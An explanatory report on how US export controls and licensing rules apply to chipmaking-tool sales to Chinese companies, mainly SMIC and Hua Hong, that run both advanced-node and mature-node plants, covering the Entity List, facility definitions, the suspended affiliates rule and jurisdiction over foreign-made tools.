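# Licensing chipmaking tools for companies that run both restricted and permitted plants

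## Chip plants, chipmaking tools and export licences

Export controls require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since 2020 the United States has applied them increasingly strictly to the machines that make computer chips, especially when the buyer is Chinese. Broadly, the aim is to hold back production of the most advanced chips while allowing trade in machines for older, ordinary chips. This is fairly easy to apply to a company that makes only one kind. But some companies make both, in different factories or in different buildings on one site. The chief example is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. For such a company, the licensing authority has to judge each sale separately, and then find out whether a machine it approved for one plant is being used for another that it would have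 refused.

### How a plant uses its tools

A chip plant, or fab, is a factory, or one building of a factory site, that makes chips on thin silicon disks called wafers. Each wafer is 200 or 300 millimetres across and carries many copies of a chip. The plant builds the circuits in layers. For a typical layer, a deposition tool lays a thin film of metal or insulating material over the whole wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist. A lithography scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the resist through a mask, a developer washes away the parts the light has altered, and an etching tool cuts into the film where the resist is gone. For the layers that form the transistors, an ion implanter also shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Cleaning and polishing tools prepare the surface, inspection tools measure the result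 and catch defects, and the wafer goes back to deposition for the next layer. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines.

A wafer may visit the same scanner or etcher many times, and between visits the machine works on other wafers, often for other customers. Whether an etching step belongs to an old process or a new one depends largely on the recipe, which includes the gas, the power, the time and the pattern that the scanner printed beforehand. Plants do reserve particular machines for particular groups of steps, to avoid contamination and keep results steady, but this is a production choice that the plant's own engineers can reverse after some requalification.

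The industry sorts its processes into "nodes" labelled in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits, though the label no longer measures any one part of the chip. US rules now class logic processes at roughly 14/16 nm or finer as advanced-node and the rest as mature-node. Chipmakers use mature processes for power-management chips, display drivers and many of the chips in cars, and advanced ones for the processors in recent phones and data centres.

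Very few chipmaking tools are used only in advanced plants or only in mature ones. The clearest example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and only the most advanced processes need. Both kinds of plant use the next most advanced machine, the immersion scanner, which prints with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. According to Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a plant needs either immersion or EUV scanners for everything between 45 nm and 7 nm, a range that runs from clearly mature processes to clearly advanced ones.

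Khan also worked through the arithmetic by which immersion scanners escaped the US control list of the time. The list measured a scanner by its minimum resolvable feature, using the formula

minimum feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. Scanners that reached 45 nm or less needed a licence. The best immersion scanners use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. They fell just outside.

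A plant can use such a scanner to make much finer circuits by splitting one layer's pattern into several, then exposing and etching each in turn. This takes longer, lowers yield and requires many extra passes through the etching and deposition tools. IAPS reports that China makes some AI chips with older machines and less efficient processes, but at lower quality and in smaller numbers. A plant without EUV scanners therefore needs more of the ordinary tools for each advanced wafer, which makes an ordinary etcher more valuable to it.

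Manufacturers make advanced chips only on 300 mm wafers, and most tools handle one wafer size, so a machine for 200 mm wafers is of little use to an advanced line. Wafer size does not prevent a company from moving a tool from a 300 mm mature line to a 300 mm advanced one.

Each licensing decision matters more because the tools are so expensive. IAPS estimates that a new plant costs $10–20 billion, with tools making up 70–80 per cent of that. Single machines start at around $5–10 million, and an EUV scanner costs nearly $400 million.

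### Export licences and the Entity List

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues export licences. Each licence authorises a particular seller to send particular goods to a particular recipient, often on conditions. Khan found that more than 98 per cent of US exports to China in 2019 fell outside export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which concerns unlicensed shipments to SMIC, summarises the reach of US export regulations. They cover everything physically in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. They can require a licence for shipments out of the country, shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports), and changes of user or use within one foreign country (in-country transfers). A US-made etcher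 in a Chinese factory therefore stays under American jurisdiction, at least in law. The regulations also cover some foreign-made tools that contain US parts or were made with US technology.

A tool may need a licence because of what it is, how it will be used or who is buying it. An EUV scanner needs one for any buyer in China. Even an ordinary tool needs one if it will be used to make advanced chips. BIS names the buyers that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods on its Entity List.

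Under the rule that put SMIC on that list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), an organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify one. For SMIC and the other organisations in the 2020 rule, the licence requirement covers all items subject to the regulations, including spare parts, and the usual exemptions do not apply. According to a law firm's note on the rule, Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* (2020), the requirement applies whether the listed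 organisation is the purchaser, the end-user, the final recipient or a party that handles the goods on the way.

A seller must apply for a licence to supply a listed entity, and each entry has a licence review policy that determines how BIS will judge the application. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under *case-by-case review*, it judges each application on its own facts, with no presumption either way. A seller who expects a refusal may not apply, and Khan points out that the licensing statistics leave out exports lost this way. Case-by-case review allows trade to continue, but BIS then depends on information about which tool is being sold, which plant it is for and what the plant will make with it.

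A single entry can combine case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. The 2020 rule added 77 organisations, 60 of which got a presumption of denial for everything. Four, including the drone maker DJI, got case-by-case review for goods needed to diagnose or treat infections and a presumption of denial for all other goods. SMIC and ten related entities also got both policies, but divided differently.

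### SMIC and its plants

SMIC is a partly state-owned foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It was founded in 2000 and has its headquarters in Shanghai. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.33 billion for 2025, the second highest in the world among companies that do only contract chipmaking. SMIC's monthly capacity passed one million wafers, measured in 200 mm equivalents, where a 300 mm wafer counts as 2.25. Its products include logic, power, analogue and radio chips, display drivers, image sensors and some kinds of memory.

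The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in November 2026 that SMIC's utilisation rate was 97.3 per cent in the third quarter, with 90.8 per cent of revenue from China (*SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). When lines are that full, a company has an ordinary commercial reason to request more mature-node tools, which may or may not be its only reason in a given case.

It is harder to establish how much of SMIC's output is advanced. In its 2026 order, BIS describes SMIC's services as running from 350 nm to 7 nm. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, argued in UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026) that the 7 nm-class process has low yields and high costs, and that the great majority of production is at 28 nm and older. Tung is not a neutral observer, but the modest profit margins Tung cites fit a business that mainly sells cheaper chips.

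SMIC's accounts do little to separate its mature production from its advanced production. The company breaks down its revenue by region, application and wafer size, but not by node. Its annual report lists seven research projects and mentions no process finer than 28 nm in describing them. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) shows that 77.4 per cent of wafer revenue came from 300 mm wafers in the first half of 2026. Both mature and advanced chips are made on wafers of that size, so wafer size, the only firm physical boundary, rules out advanced production for less than a quarter of wafer revenue.

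SMIC's main sites are in Shanghai, Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, and each plant is usually owned by a subsidiary. The interim report names nine major subsidiaries. Four are SMIC Shanghai, SMIC Beijing, SMIC Tianjin and SMIC Shenzhen. The other five are Semiconductor Manufacturing North China (SMNC), South China (SMSC), Beijing (SMBC), Oriental (SMOC) and Tianjin-Xiqing (SMTC). The names can mislead, because SMIC Beijing and SMBC are separate companies, SMNC is also in Beijing, and SMSC's listed address is in Shanghai despite the "South China" in its name. According to Tung, SMIC sets up most of its large new plants as joint ventures, with national and local state funds as minority owners, and the number of legal entities grows as the company does.

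### The letter and the listing of 2020

For most of its history SMIC had little trouble buying American machines. In 2007 it became a "validated end-user", a status that lets approved buyers receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The United States withdrew the status in 2016 at SMIC's request. Khan thinks SMIC was probably working, or planning to work, with the Chinese government in a way that would have broken the terms. By then many tools needed no licence anyway. Between 2016 and 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's order, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied Materials, the largest US toolmaker, for about $1.4 billion. Most were legally exported without a licence, and many are still in use.

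On 25 September 2020, BIS sent Applied Materials an *is-informed letter*, a notice telling a named company that it now needs a licence for certain sales. Khan records that other US toolmakers also received notice. BIS cited "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Caixin Global's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020). SMIC replied that it had no relationship with the Chinese armed forces and made nothing for military users. The letter had limited reach because it rested on military-use rules that cover only some US goods. One person familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg that it was a compromise within the Trump administration. For the goods it did cover, the standard was strict, since applications under the military rules face a presumption of denial, according to Khan.

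The Entity List rule followed on 18 December 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian industry at the service of the armed forces, and evidence that SMIC had dealings with "entities of concern" in China's defence industry. Sellers now needed a licence to supply SMIC with any item subject to the regulations. The Bureau applied a presumption of denial to items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes" (defined in the rule as 10 nm and below, including EUV technology) and reviewed all other items case by case.

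The strict half of the policy applied only to items "uniquely" required to make chips at 10 nm or below. An EUV scanner plainly qualifies, but SMIC already could not get one, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, had declined to renew the export licence for the scanner it ordered in 2018. Read literally, the word excludes an immersion scanner or ion implanter that also serves a 45 nm process. The strict half therefore covered few machines that SMIC could otherwise have hoped to buy, and most decisions were made case by case. The listing had extended the licence requirement to more goods, but for most of them it set a milder test than the military rules did.

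The licensing policy also differed by item rather than by plant. All eleven SMIC entities received an identically worded policy, whatever each made. BIS has since changed the rules, notably in December 2024, when it put some SMIC companies under the stricter terms of Footnote 5, a designation that extends US control to many tools made abroad.

Each entry in the 2020 rule lists a name, any aliases and one or more street addresses. SMIC Shenzhen's has three addresses. SMSC's lists the fifth floor of Building 3 at 18 Zhangjiang Road in Shanghai, which is also the parent company's street number and looks more like a registered office than a production floor. A licence similarly authorises delivery of a described machine to a named company at a stated place. Once the machine is there, engineers can change its recipe, feed it wafers from another building or move it. Applied Materials alone applied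 for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. For each, BIS had a buyer and an address, but had to judge for itself what the tool would make and whether it would stay at that address.

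## Working out which plants are restricted

US rules restrict a plant if it meets either of two tests, and a restricted plant can receive US chipmaking tools only under licence. The technical test covers any building that produces advanced-node chips, whoever owns it, and sellers need a licence for anything that helps to make chips there. The other test covers any buyer on the Entity List, whatever its plant makes. Both tests lead to the same result at SMIC's most advanced plant, but the results may differ at several of its newer plants, where the outcome depends on a rule that BIS has suspended until January 2027.

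### The thresholds for an advanced chip

The thresholds stand in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the export regulations. A chip is advanced-node if it meets any one of the criteria for its type. As of August 2026 they were:

| Chip type | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors and similar chips) | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nm or less |
| NAND (flash memory, used for storage) | 128 layers or more |
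| DRAM (working memory) | Memory cell area below 0.0026 µm², or density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

The logic criterion has two parts, transistor structure and node, because node names are unreliable. A planar transistor lies flat in the surface of the silicon, while the channel of a non-planar one stands up as a fin or consists of stacked sheets. A process sold as "22 nm" would count as advanced if it used fins. For the node, BIS refers to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, so a chipmaker cannot avoid the threshold by marketing its process under a larger number.

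Secondary accounts give other figures. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House and State Department official's testimony to a House subcommittee, puts the NAND threshold at 144 layers and the DRAM threshold at a half-pitch of 18 nm. By those figures, a plant making 128-layer NAND would be permitted, although the rule text restricts it.

The DRAM figure in the testimony was once correct. BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of slides by agency officials, traces how the line moved. In October 2022 it was a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, half-pitch being half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern. In December 2024 BIS replaced this with a cell area below 0.0019 µm² or a density above 0.288 gigabits per mm², and in January 2025 it changed the numbers again to the present ones. In the usual DRAM layout one memory cell takes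 up about six squares, each with sides one half-pitch long, so an 18 nm half-pitch gives

6 × 18 nm × 18 nm = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm².

The December 2024 figure therefore left the threshold roughly where it had been but restated it as something an engineer can measure on a finished chip. The January 2025 figure of 0.0026 µm² moved the threshold to the equivalent of a half-pitch of about 21 nm, which covers older DRAM. The density criterion also covers fairly ordinary products, since a 16-gigabit die smaller than 80 mm² exceeds 0.20 gigabits per mm².

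BIS made the change because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI processors. The December numbers covered plants able to make dies for HBM3, and the January numbers added those able to make dies for the older HBM2. Counting through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through a die and join it to the others in a stack, helps to separate HBM dies from other DRAM. According to BIS's slides, the revision covered DRAM plants that the December definition had left out, so these plants became restricted within six weeks without changing what they made.

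Another rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and amends the parts of the regulations that contain the glossary and the technical test. Its summary lists changes for data centres, chip exporters and chip packagers, but none to the thresholds for plants.

### Building, site and company

The technical test applies to a "facility", which BIS defines as "a building or outdoor area" where people use an item made for a particular purpose. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), BIS said that if one building on a campus does 14 nm work and another does 28 nm work, each is a separate facility. The 28 nm building stays permitted even if it shares an address and an owner with the 14 nm one, but the seller must take enough care to ensure that its goods serve only the unrestricted building.

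If the 14 nm and 28 nm lines share one building, however, the whole building is restricted. A company that fits a small advanced line into a large mature plant puts the mature plant's supply of American tools at risk, which it can avoid by putting the advanced line in a separate building next door. The rule gives companies a reason to separate their lines formally and physically, but it does much less to stop wafers, tools and engineers from moving between the buildings.

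BIS closed part of this gap in December 2024 by adding a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping. It applies when a plant is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, for example by a wafer bridge, an enclosed track that carries wafers between buildings. Unless a BIS advisory opinion resolves the matter, the two buildings count as one facility, so the less advanced plant is restricted too. Unconnected buildings on the same site still count as separate facilities.

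Research plants are harder to classify. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's note on guidance from December 2023, says that BIS counts a research and development fab as a facility if it does development and product engineering, even without volume manufacturing. But the technical test is whether the facility *produces* advanced-node chips. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024) reported that one questioner asked whether a plant falls outside the control as a pure development site if it makes only prototypes, which are not for sale, and cannot manufacture in series. BIS declined to answer without more information and suggested an advisory opinion. The question matters because every new process goes through a prototype stage, often in a building already making older chips for customers.

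The boundary is clearer at the other end of the chain, where assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production for this purpose as long as they leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

### When the seller does not know

Sellers rarely see everything that happens inside a customer's plant, so the rule has to deal with ignorance. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, which is section 744.23 of the regulations, treats two situations differently for plants in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo:

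- If the seller knows that a plant produces advanced-node chips, it needs a licence for *any* item subject to US rules that will be used to develop or produce chips there, however ordinary the item.
- If the seller knows that the plant makes chips but does not know whether any are advanced-node, it needs a licence for chip-related equipment, materials, software and technology.

Under the test for restricted plants, a toolmaker can ship chipmaking tools without a licence only if it has grounds to believe that the buyer's plant is mature-node. If it is unsure, it has to apply for a licence.

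"Knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which BIS can infer from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. For example, a company selling an etcher to a plant cannot rely on the owner's description of it as a 28 nm line if the company's own service engineers have reported equipment there for much finer work. For Americans who support Chinese plants, BIS's list of appropriate checks includes public information, proprietary market data, end-use statements and the capability of the tools themselves. An order for tools more precise than the buyer's stated process needs is a reason to doubt the buyer's description.

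When BIS reviews an application for a restricted plant, it also considers where the owner is headquartered, so two plants in the same Chinese city running the same process can be treated in opposite ways. Companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial, with a few exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country get a presumption of approval, provided they are not majority-owned from China or another embargoed country.

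### SMIC's companies on the Entity List

When a company is on the Entity List, the seller needs to establish only who the buyer is, which removes much of the guesswork. SMIC's 2020 listing left most tools to case-by-case review. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), in force from 2 December 2024, tightened the terms for all eleven SMIC entries. It also added 140 organisations to the list, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their suppliers.

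Sixteen organisations, seven of them already on the Entity List, received a Footnote 5 mark. The mark records a finding that an organisation is involved in developing or producing advanced-node chips, or risks becoming involved. It extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made tools under the foreign direct product rule. The technical test no longer applies to these organisations, because the Entity List now governs sales to them and BIS exempts those items from the advanced-plant provisions of section 744.23. McGuire seems to mean the same sixteen when he refers to "sixteen Chinese fabs", but they include laboratories and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so they are not a list of advanced plants.

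The table gives the status of the SMIC entries under the December 2024 terms. The last row covers three newer plants that have no listing of their own. SJ Semiconductor appears among the entries although SMIC sold its stake in 2021.

| Company | On the Entity List | Footnote 5 | Licence review policy | Evidence about process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC (parent) | Yes | Yes | Presumption of denial, except case-by-case review of items for 200 mm production at a 200 mm plant | 350 nm to 7 nm across the group, as BIS describes it |
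| SMSC ("SMIC South") | Yes | Yes | Presumption of denial | Home of China's largest 7 nm line |
| SMIC Beijing; SMNC | Yes | Yes | Presumption of denial | Footnote 5 finding; no node given |
| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | Yes, added December 2024 | Yes | Presumption of denial | Footnote 5 finding; no node given |
| SMIC Shanghai; SMIC Tianjin; SMIC Shenzhen | Yes | No | Presumption of denial, except case-by-case review mainly where an uncontrolled foreign tool does the same job | No Footnote 5 finding |
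| Ningbo Semiconductor; SJ Semiconductor; SMIC Holdings; SMIC Hong Kong International | Yes | No | As in the row above | No Footnote 5 finding |
| SMBC (Jingcheng); SMOC (Lingang); SMTC (Xiqing) | No | No | None by name; the technical test applies | SMIC's annual report mentions no process finer than 28 nm |

There is little evidence of which process node each plant runs. SMSC is the only plant with a node reported by an outside source, McGuire's testimony. A Footnote 5 finding can rest on a risk of future work as well as on present production, so it does not show that SMIC Beijing or SMNC was making advanced chips in 2024. For the unlisted plants, the only evidence is the company's own account.

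The parent's terms come closest to separating restricted plants from permitted ones. BIS presumes denial for everything except items used to produce 200 mm wafers at a 200 mm plant. Since manufacturers make advanced chips only on 300 mm wafers, an official can check this condition from the machine's specification, without relying on what the buyer promises to make. The exception does not cover a 300 mm line making 40 nm display drivers, although that line is as mature in the regulatory sense as any 200 mm one.

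Seven of the SMIC entries have the looser policy, which BIS sets by reference to section 744.23. Applications under it still face a presumption of denial unless one of that section's grounds for case-by-case review applies. One ground concerns certain chips and does not help a toolmaker. Another is a catch-all for applications not covered elsewhere, which seems never to apply to Chinese-owned companies because the presumption of denial already covers them all. The ground that matters for tools applies when a foreign-made item outside this section's licence requirements performs the same function as the American one. It spares an American seller a near-automatic refusal when the customer could buy the machine elsewhere. It does not depend on how advanced the plant is, so a purely mature plant with no foreign supplier for a given tool would still face a presumption of denial.

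The December 2024 rule also shows that BIS can grade listed plants more finely than it has for SMIC. BIS listed Wuhan Xinxin because of a risk that it would move into advanced production. The company received a Footnote 5 mark but became eligible for a new licence exception, Restricted Fabrication Facility, which lets sellers ship certain less sensitive tools without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which BIS linked to Huawei's plans for domestic advanced chips, face a presumption of denial for a specified group of sensitive tools and case-by-case review for the rest.

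By contrast, BIS listed SMIC Advanced Technology R&D largely because of where its purchases might end up. The agency found that the company and a Beijing research centre had acquired, or tried to acquire, US tools or components that risked supporting advanced production at plants of other listed companies.

The rule also revised SMSC's addresses, which helps sellers who check the delivery address as well as the name on the order.

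### The subsidiaries with no listing

SMIC has kept building plants since 2020. McGuire testified in November 2025 that three of its sites were missing from the Entity List: Jingcheng in Beijing, Lingang in Shanghai and Xiqing in Tianjin, which belong to SMBC, SMOC and SMTC. McGuire argued that listing companies one at a time cannot keep pace with China's construction and its complex corporate structures, and these three plants are good evidence of this.

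National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that a parent's presence on the Entity List has traditionally not affected a legally distinct subsidiary that was not on it. Under that approach, a seller to the Lingang company would apply the technical test. If it had good grounds to believe that the plant made only mature chips, it could ship any tool that did not need a licence for some other reason. It would still have to make sure that no listed SMIC company bought the goods or handled them on the way, since either would trigger the licence requirement. An order for Lingang therefore needs a licence if the parent signs it, but may not if SMOC does.

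BIS issued its affiliates rule on 29 September 2025 to end this. The rule extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties directly or indirectly own at least 50 per cent. Stakes are added together, so 30 per cent held by one listed company and 20 per cent held by another are enough. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), when several listed owners together reach the threshold, the affiliate is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them, even if the owner under those terms holds a smaller stake than the others. If one owner is subject to a foreign direct product rule, so is the affiliate.

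If the SMIC parent company held 31 per cent of a new plant, SMIC Holdings 20 per cent and state funds the remaining 49 per cent, the rule would cover the plant because the two listed companies would together own 51 per cent. The parent's stricter terms would apply, even though SMIC Holdings has a looser review policy and no Footnote 5 mark. The plant would therefore face a presumption of denial for anything other than 200 mm production, as well as the controls on foreign-made tools.

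If the state funds hold 51 per cent of a plant but SMIC appoints the board and runs it, the affiliates rule would not cover the plant automatically, because the rule counts only ownership. Company accounts generally treat a controlled business as a subsidiary even where the parent holds a minority of the shares. SMIC's list of subsidiaries is therefore a poor guide to which plants the rule would reach, and a seller would need the shareholdings. A modest change in the state funds' stakes could determine whether the rule covers a plant.

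The rule was in force for about six weeks. After the United States and China reached a trade truce at Busan on 30 October 2025, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) stayed it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. In exchange, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, in a final rule published on 9 November that did not change the suspended text. Unless BIS acts again, the requirements will take effect again when the suspension ends.

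As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended, so it does not extend SMIC's listing to its unlisted subsidiaries. It could do so within weeks for any subsidiary that is at least half owned by listed companies. Whether it does depends at least as much on trade diplomacy as on anything the plants do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the agency gave no substantive reason for the extension, which ends on the same date as the truce.

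The same law firm thinks one red flag in the affiliates rule still applies despite the suspension. Under it, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. The firm's reading looks doubtful, because the suspension covers the rule's amendments to part 732 of the regulations, where BIS keeps its red-flag guidance. A careful toolmaker would ask about ownership anyway, because plant orders take so long to fill that the rule could return before delivery.

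### Hua Hong in April 2026

A plant that had looked mature shows how the tests cope with change better than SMIC's best-known plants, which have been under suspicion for years. Hua Hong Group, China's second-largest chipmaker, was known mainly for mature chips, and one of its companies, Hua Hong Grace, was a validated end-user until BIS removed it from that programme in December 2024. Hua Hong Grace still does a good deal of mature work. Li (2026), in *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process*, reported stable mass production at 40 nm and a growing 300 mm line in Wuxi. A sister company, Huali Microelectronics, runs Fab 6 in Shanghai. The December 2024 rule added neither company to the Entity List.

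In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent is-informed letters to at least a handful of chip equipment companies, ordering them to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 and Fab 8a. This comes from a Reuters report, carried by Newsmax, that cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They believed the recipients included the three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The letters covered tools and other materials, and also aimed to stop shipments to Huali.

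Huali's website described Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm plant, which would make it mature if its transistors were planar. US officials believed the two plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. Reuters had reported in March that research on a 7 nm process began at the Fab 6 site in 2025, with help from the toolmaker SiCarrier, and that Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Other sources told Reuters that Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

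A plant can sell 28 nm chips, and accurately list only those on its website, while developing a 7 nm process in the same building. But the public evidence for Hua Hong's reported 7 nm work comes from unnamed sources. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Hua Hong did not immediately respond. The best independent support is circumstantial. BIS had already put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, citing the risk that it would help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China.

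Under the technical test alone, Fab 6 was hard to classify in early 2026. A building is restricted once *production* of advanced-node chips occurs there, and Huali's reported 7 nm work was still research and development. Whether trial wafers count as production is similar to the question about prototype plants that BIS had declined to answer in general terms. Once Huali started selling 7 nm wafers from the building, the whole building would clearly be restricted, including its 28 nm line, but much of the equipment would have arrived by then.

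Fab 8a was even harder to classify. It was not listed on the company's website, and Reuters' sources believed it was under construction. Chipmakers buy most of a plant's tools before it produces any chips, so a test based on current production works least well when the largest orders are placed.

Section 744.23 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will be used in, or diverted to, advanced production. BIS does not have to show that such production has begun. Letters are also quick because BIS can send them without writing a rule. The Commerce Department sent such letters to the three toolmakers in 2022, then turned those restrictions into general regulations. Reuters notes that under the Trump administration the letters have not always become regulations.

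A letter binds only the company that receives it. After April 2026, Fab 6 was a restricted plant for the recipients, but a smaller supplier with no letter still had to apply the general test itself. Such a supplier would have had trouble arguing, after the news reports, that it knew Fab 6 was a mature plant, and if it did not know, it needed a licence for chipmaking equipment anyway. Foreign suppliers outside US jurisdiction did not face these limits, and Reuters reported that Hua Hong might replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. McGuire called the letters "overdue and welcome" but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

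The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, or what BIS has told it, at the time of export, reexport or transfer, not when it signed the contract. A toolmaker could have accepted an order for Fab 6 as a 28 nm plant, built the machine and then found that it could no longer ship it. One of Reuters' sources said US suppliers could lose billions of dollars, especially those equipping a plant under construction or one retooling for more advanced chips. BIS considers "contract sanctity", among other factors, when it reviews an application under this section, but a seller with an existing contract still has to apply.

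When BIS changes a plant's status through a published rule, it sometimes lets goods already in transit continue to the plant. Under the December 2024 rule, most shipments aboard a carrier on 2 December could continue if they arrived by 2 January 2025. This did not apply to machines still in the seller's warehouse on 2 December.

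## Reviewing an application to sell a tool

BIS reviews an order for Fab 6, or for one of SMIC's plants, only if the sale needs a US licence. The toolmaker has to decide whether it does, often before anyone in government knows about the order. If it wrongly concludes that it needs no licence, nobody reviews the sale. This is how Applied Materials shipped tools to SMIC without a licence.

### Whether the sale needs a licence

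US rules can require a licence because of the country, the use or the buyer, and which of these applies depends on the kind of tool. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a think tank's analysis of the December 2024 rules, separates tools useful only for advanced chips from a much larger group of "node-agnostic" tools, which serve old and new processes alike. BIS controls the advanced-only tools by country, so they need a licence for any buyer in China, even one that makes only mature chips. It controls node-agnostic tools by use and by buyer, through the two tests for restricted plants. A node-agnostic etcher therefore needs a licence if it is going to an unlisted company's 7 nm building or to any plant of SMIC Shenzhen, but not if it is going to an unlisted company's 28 nm plant that the seller has good grounds to think is mature.

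Immersion scanners fall on both sides of this division, and BIS separates them by overlay, the error in placing one printed layer on top of another. Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades in the chip industry, explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that the rules use single-machine overlay, for which engineers print both layers on the same scanner. The Dutch controls of June 2023 covered scanners with an error below 1.5 nm. In October 2023 the United States added those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, which include ASML's widely sold NXT:1980Di. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War*, thought the new rule would keep the 1980Di out of China if BIS enforced it.

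Government officials told CSIS that the country-wide limit starts at the NXT:2000i, a newer model than the 1980i. CNAS (2025), another think tank, noted that less advanced immersion tools are off limits only to particular companies. In October 2026 Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the controls still allow the 1980i into China and that it is good enough for 7 nm logic. He estimated that China imported about 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025. A 2026 bill, H.R. 8170, would ban sales and servicing of these scanners anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Without such a ban, whether a Chinese plant can have a 1980i depends mainly on who owns the plant and what it makes.

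### Tools made abroad

Many of the machines SMIC wants come from Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, or from American companies' factories in Asia. US law applies to them in two ways, based on what the tools contain and how they are made.

The test of contents is the *de minimis* rule. It compares the value of the controlled US-origin parts with the value of the whole tool:

US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished tool.

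The test usually covers a foreign-made tool if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. If a Japanese company sells an etcher for $8 million and it contains $1 million of these parts, the share is 12.5 per cent and the etcher falls outside US jurisdiction under this test. With $2.5 million of these parts, the share would be 31 per cent, and a sale to a listed buyer would need a US licence. Khan notes that American intellectual property built into a physical product does not count towards the total, so a tool can depend heavily on US designs and stay below the threshold.

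BIS has since cut the threshold to zero for the cases it cares about most. According to Fuller, it lowered the threshold for certain lithography machines from 25 per cent to zero in October 2023. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) did the same for many other chipmaking tools that contain a US-origin chip. The zero threshold applies to advanced-only tools shipped anywhere in China, and to a long list of more ordinary tools when the buyer has a Footnote 5 mark.

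The test of how a tool was made is the *foreign direct product rule*. It gives the United States jurisdiction over some goods because their makers used American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The December 2024 rule added two versions for chipmaking tools. One covers advanced-only tools bound for China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers the longer list of tools when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that a Footnote 5 organisation is a party to the deal. In either case a foreign tool qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

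- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- It comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind.

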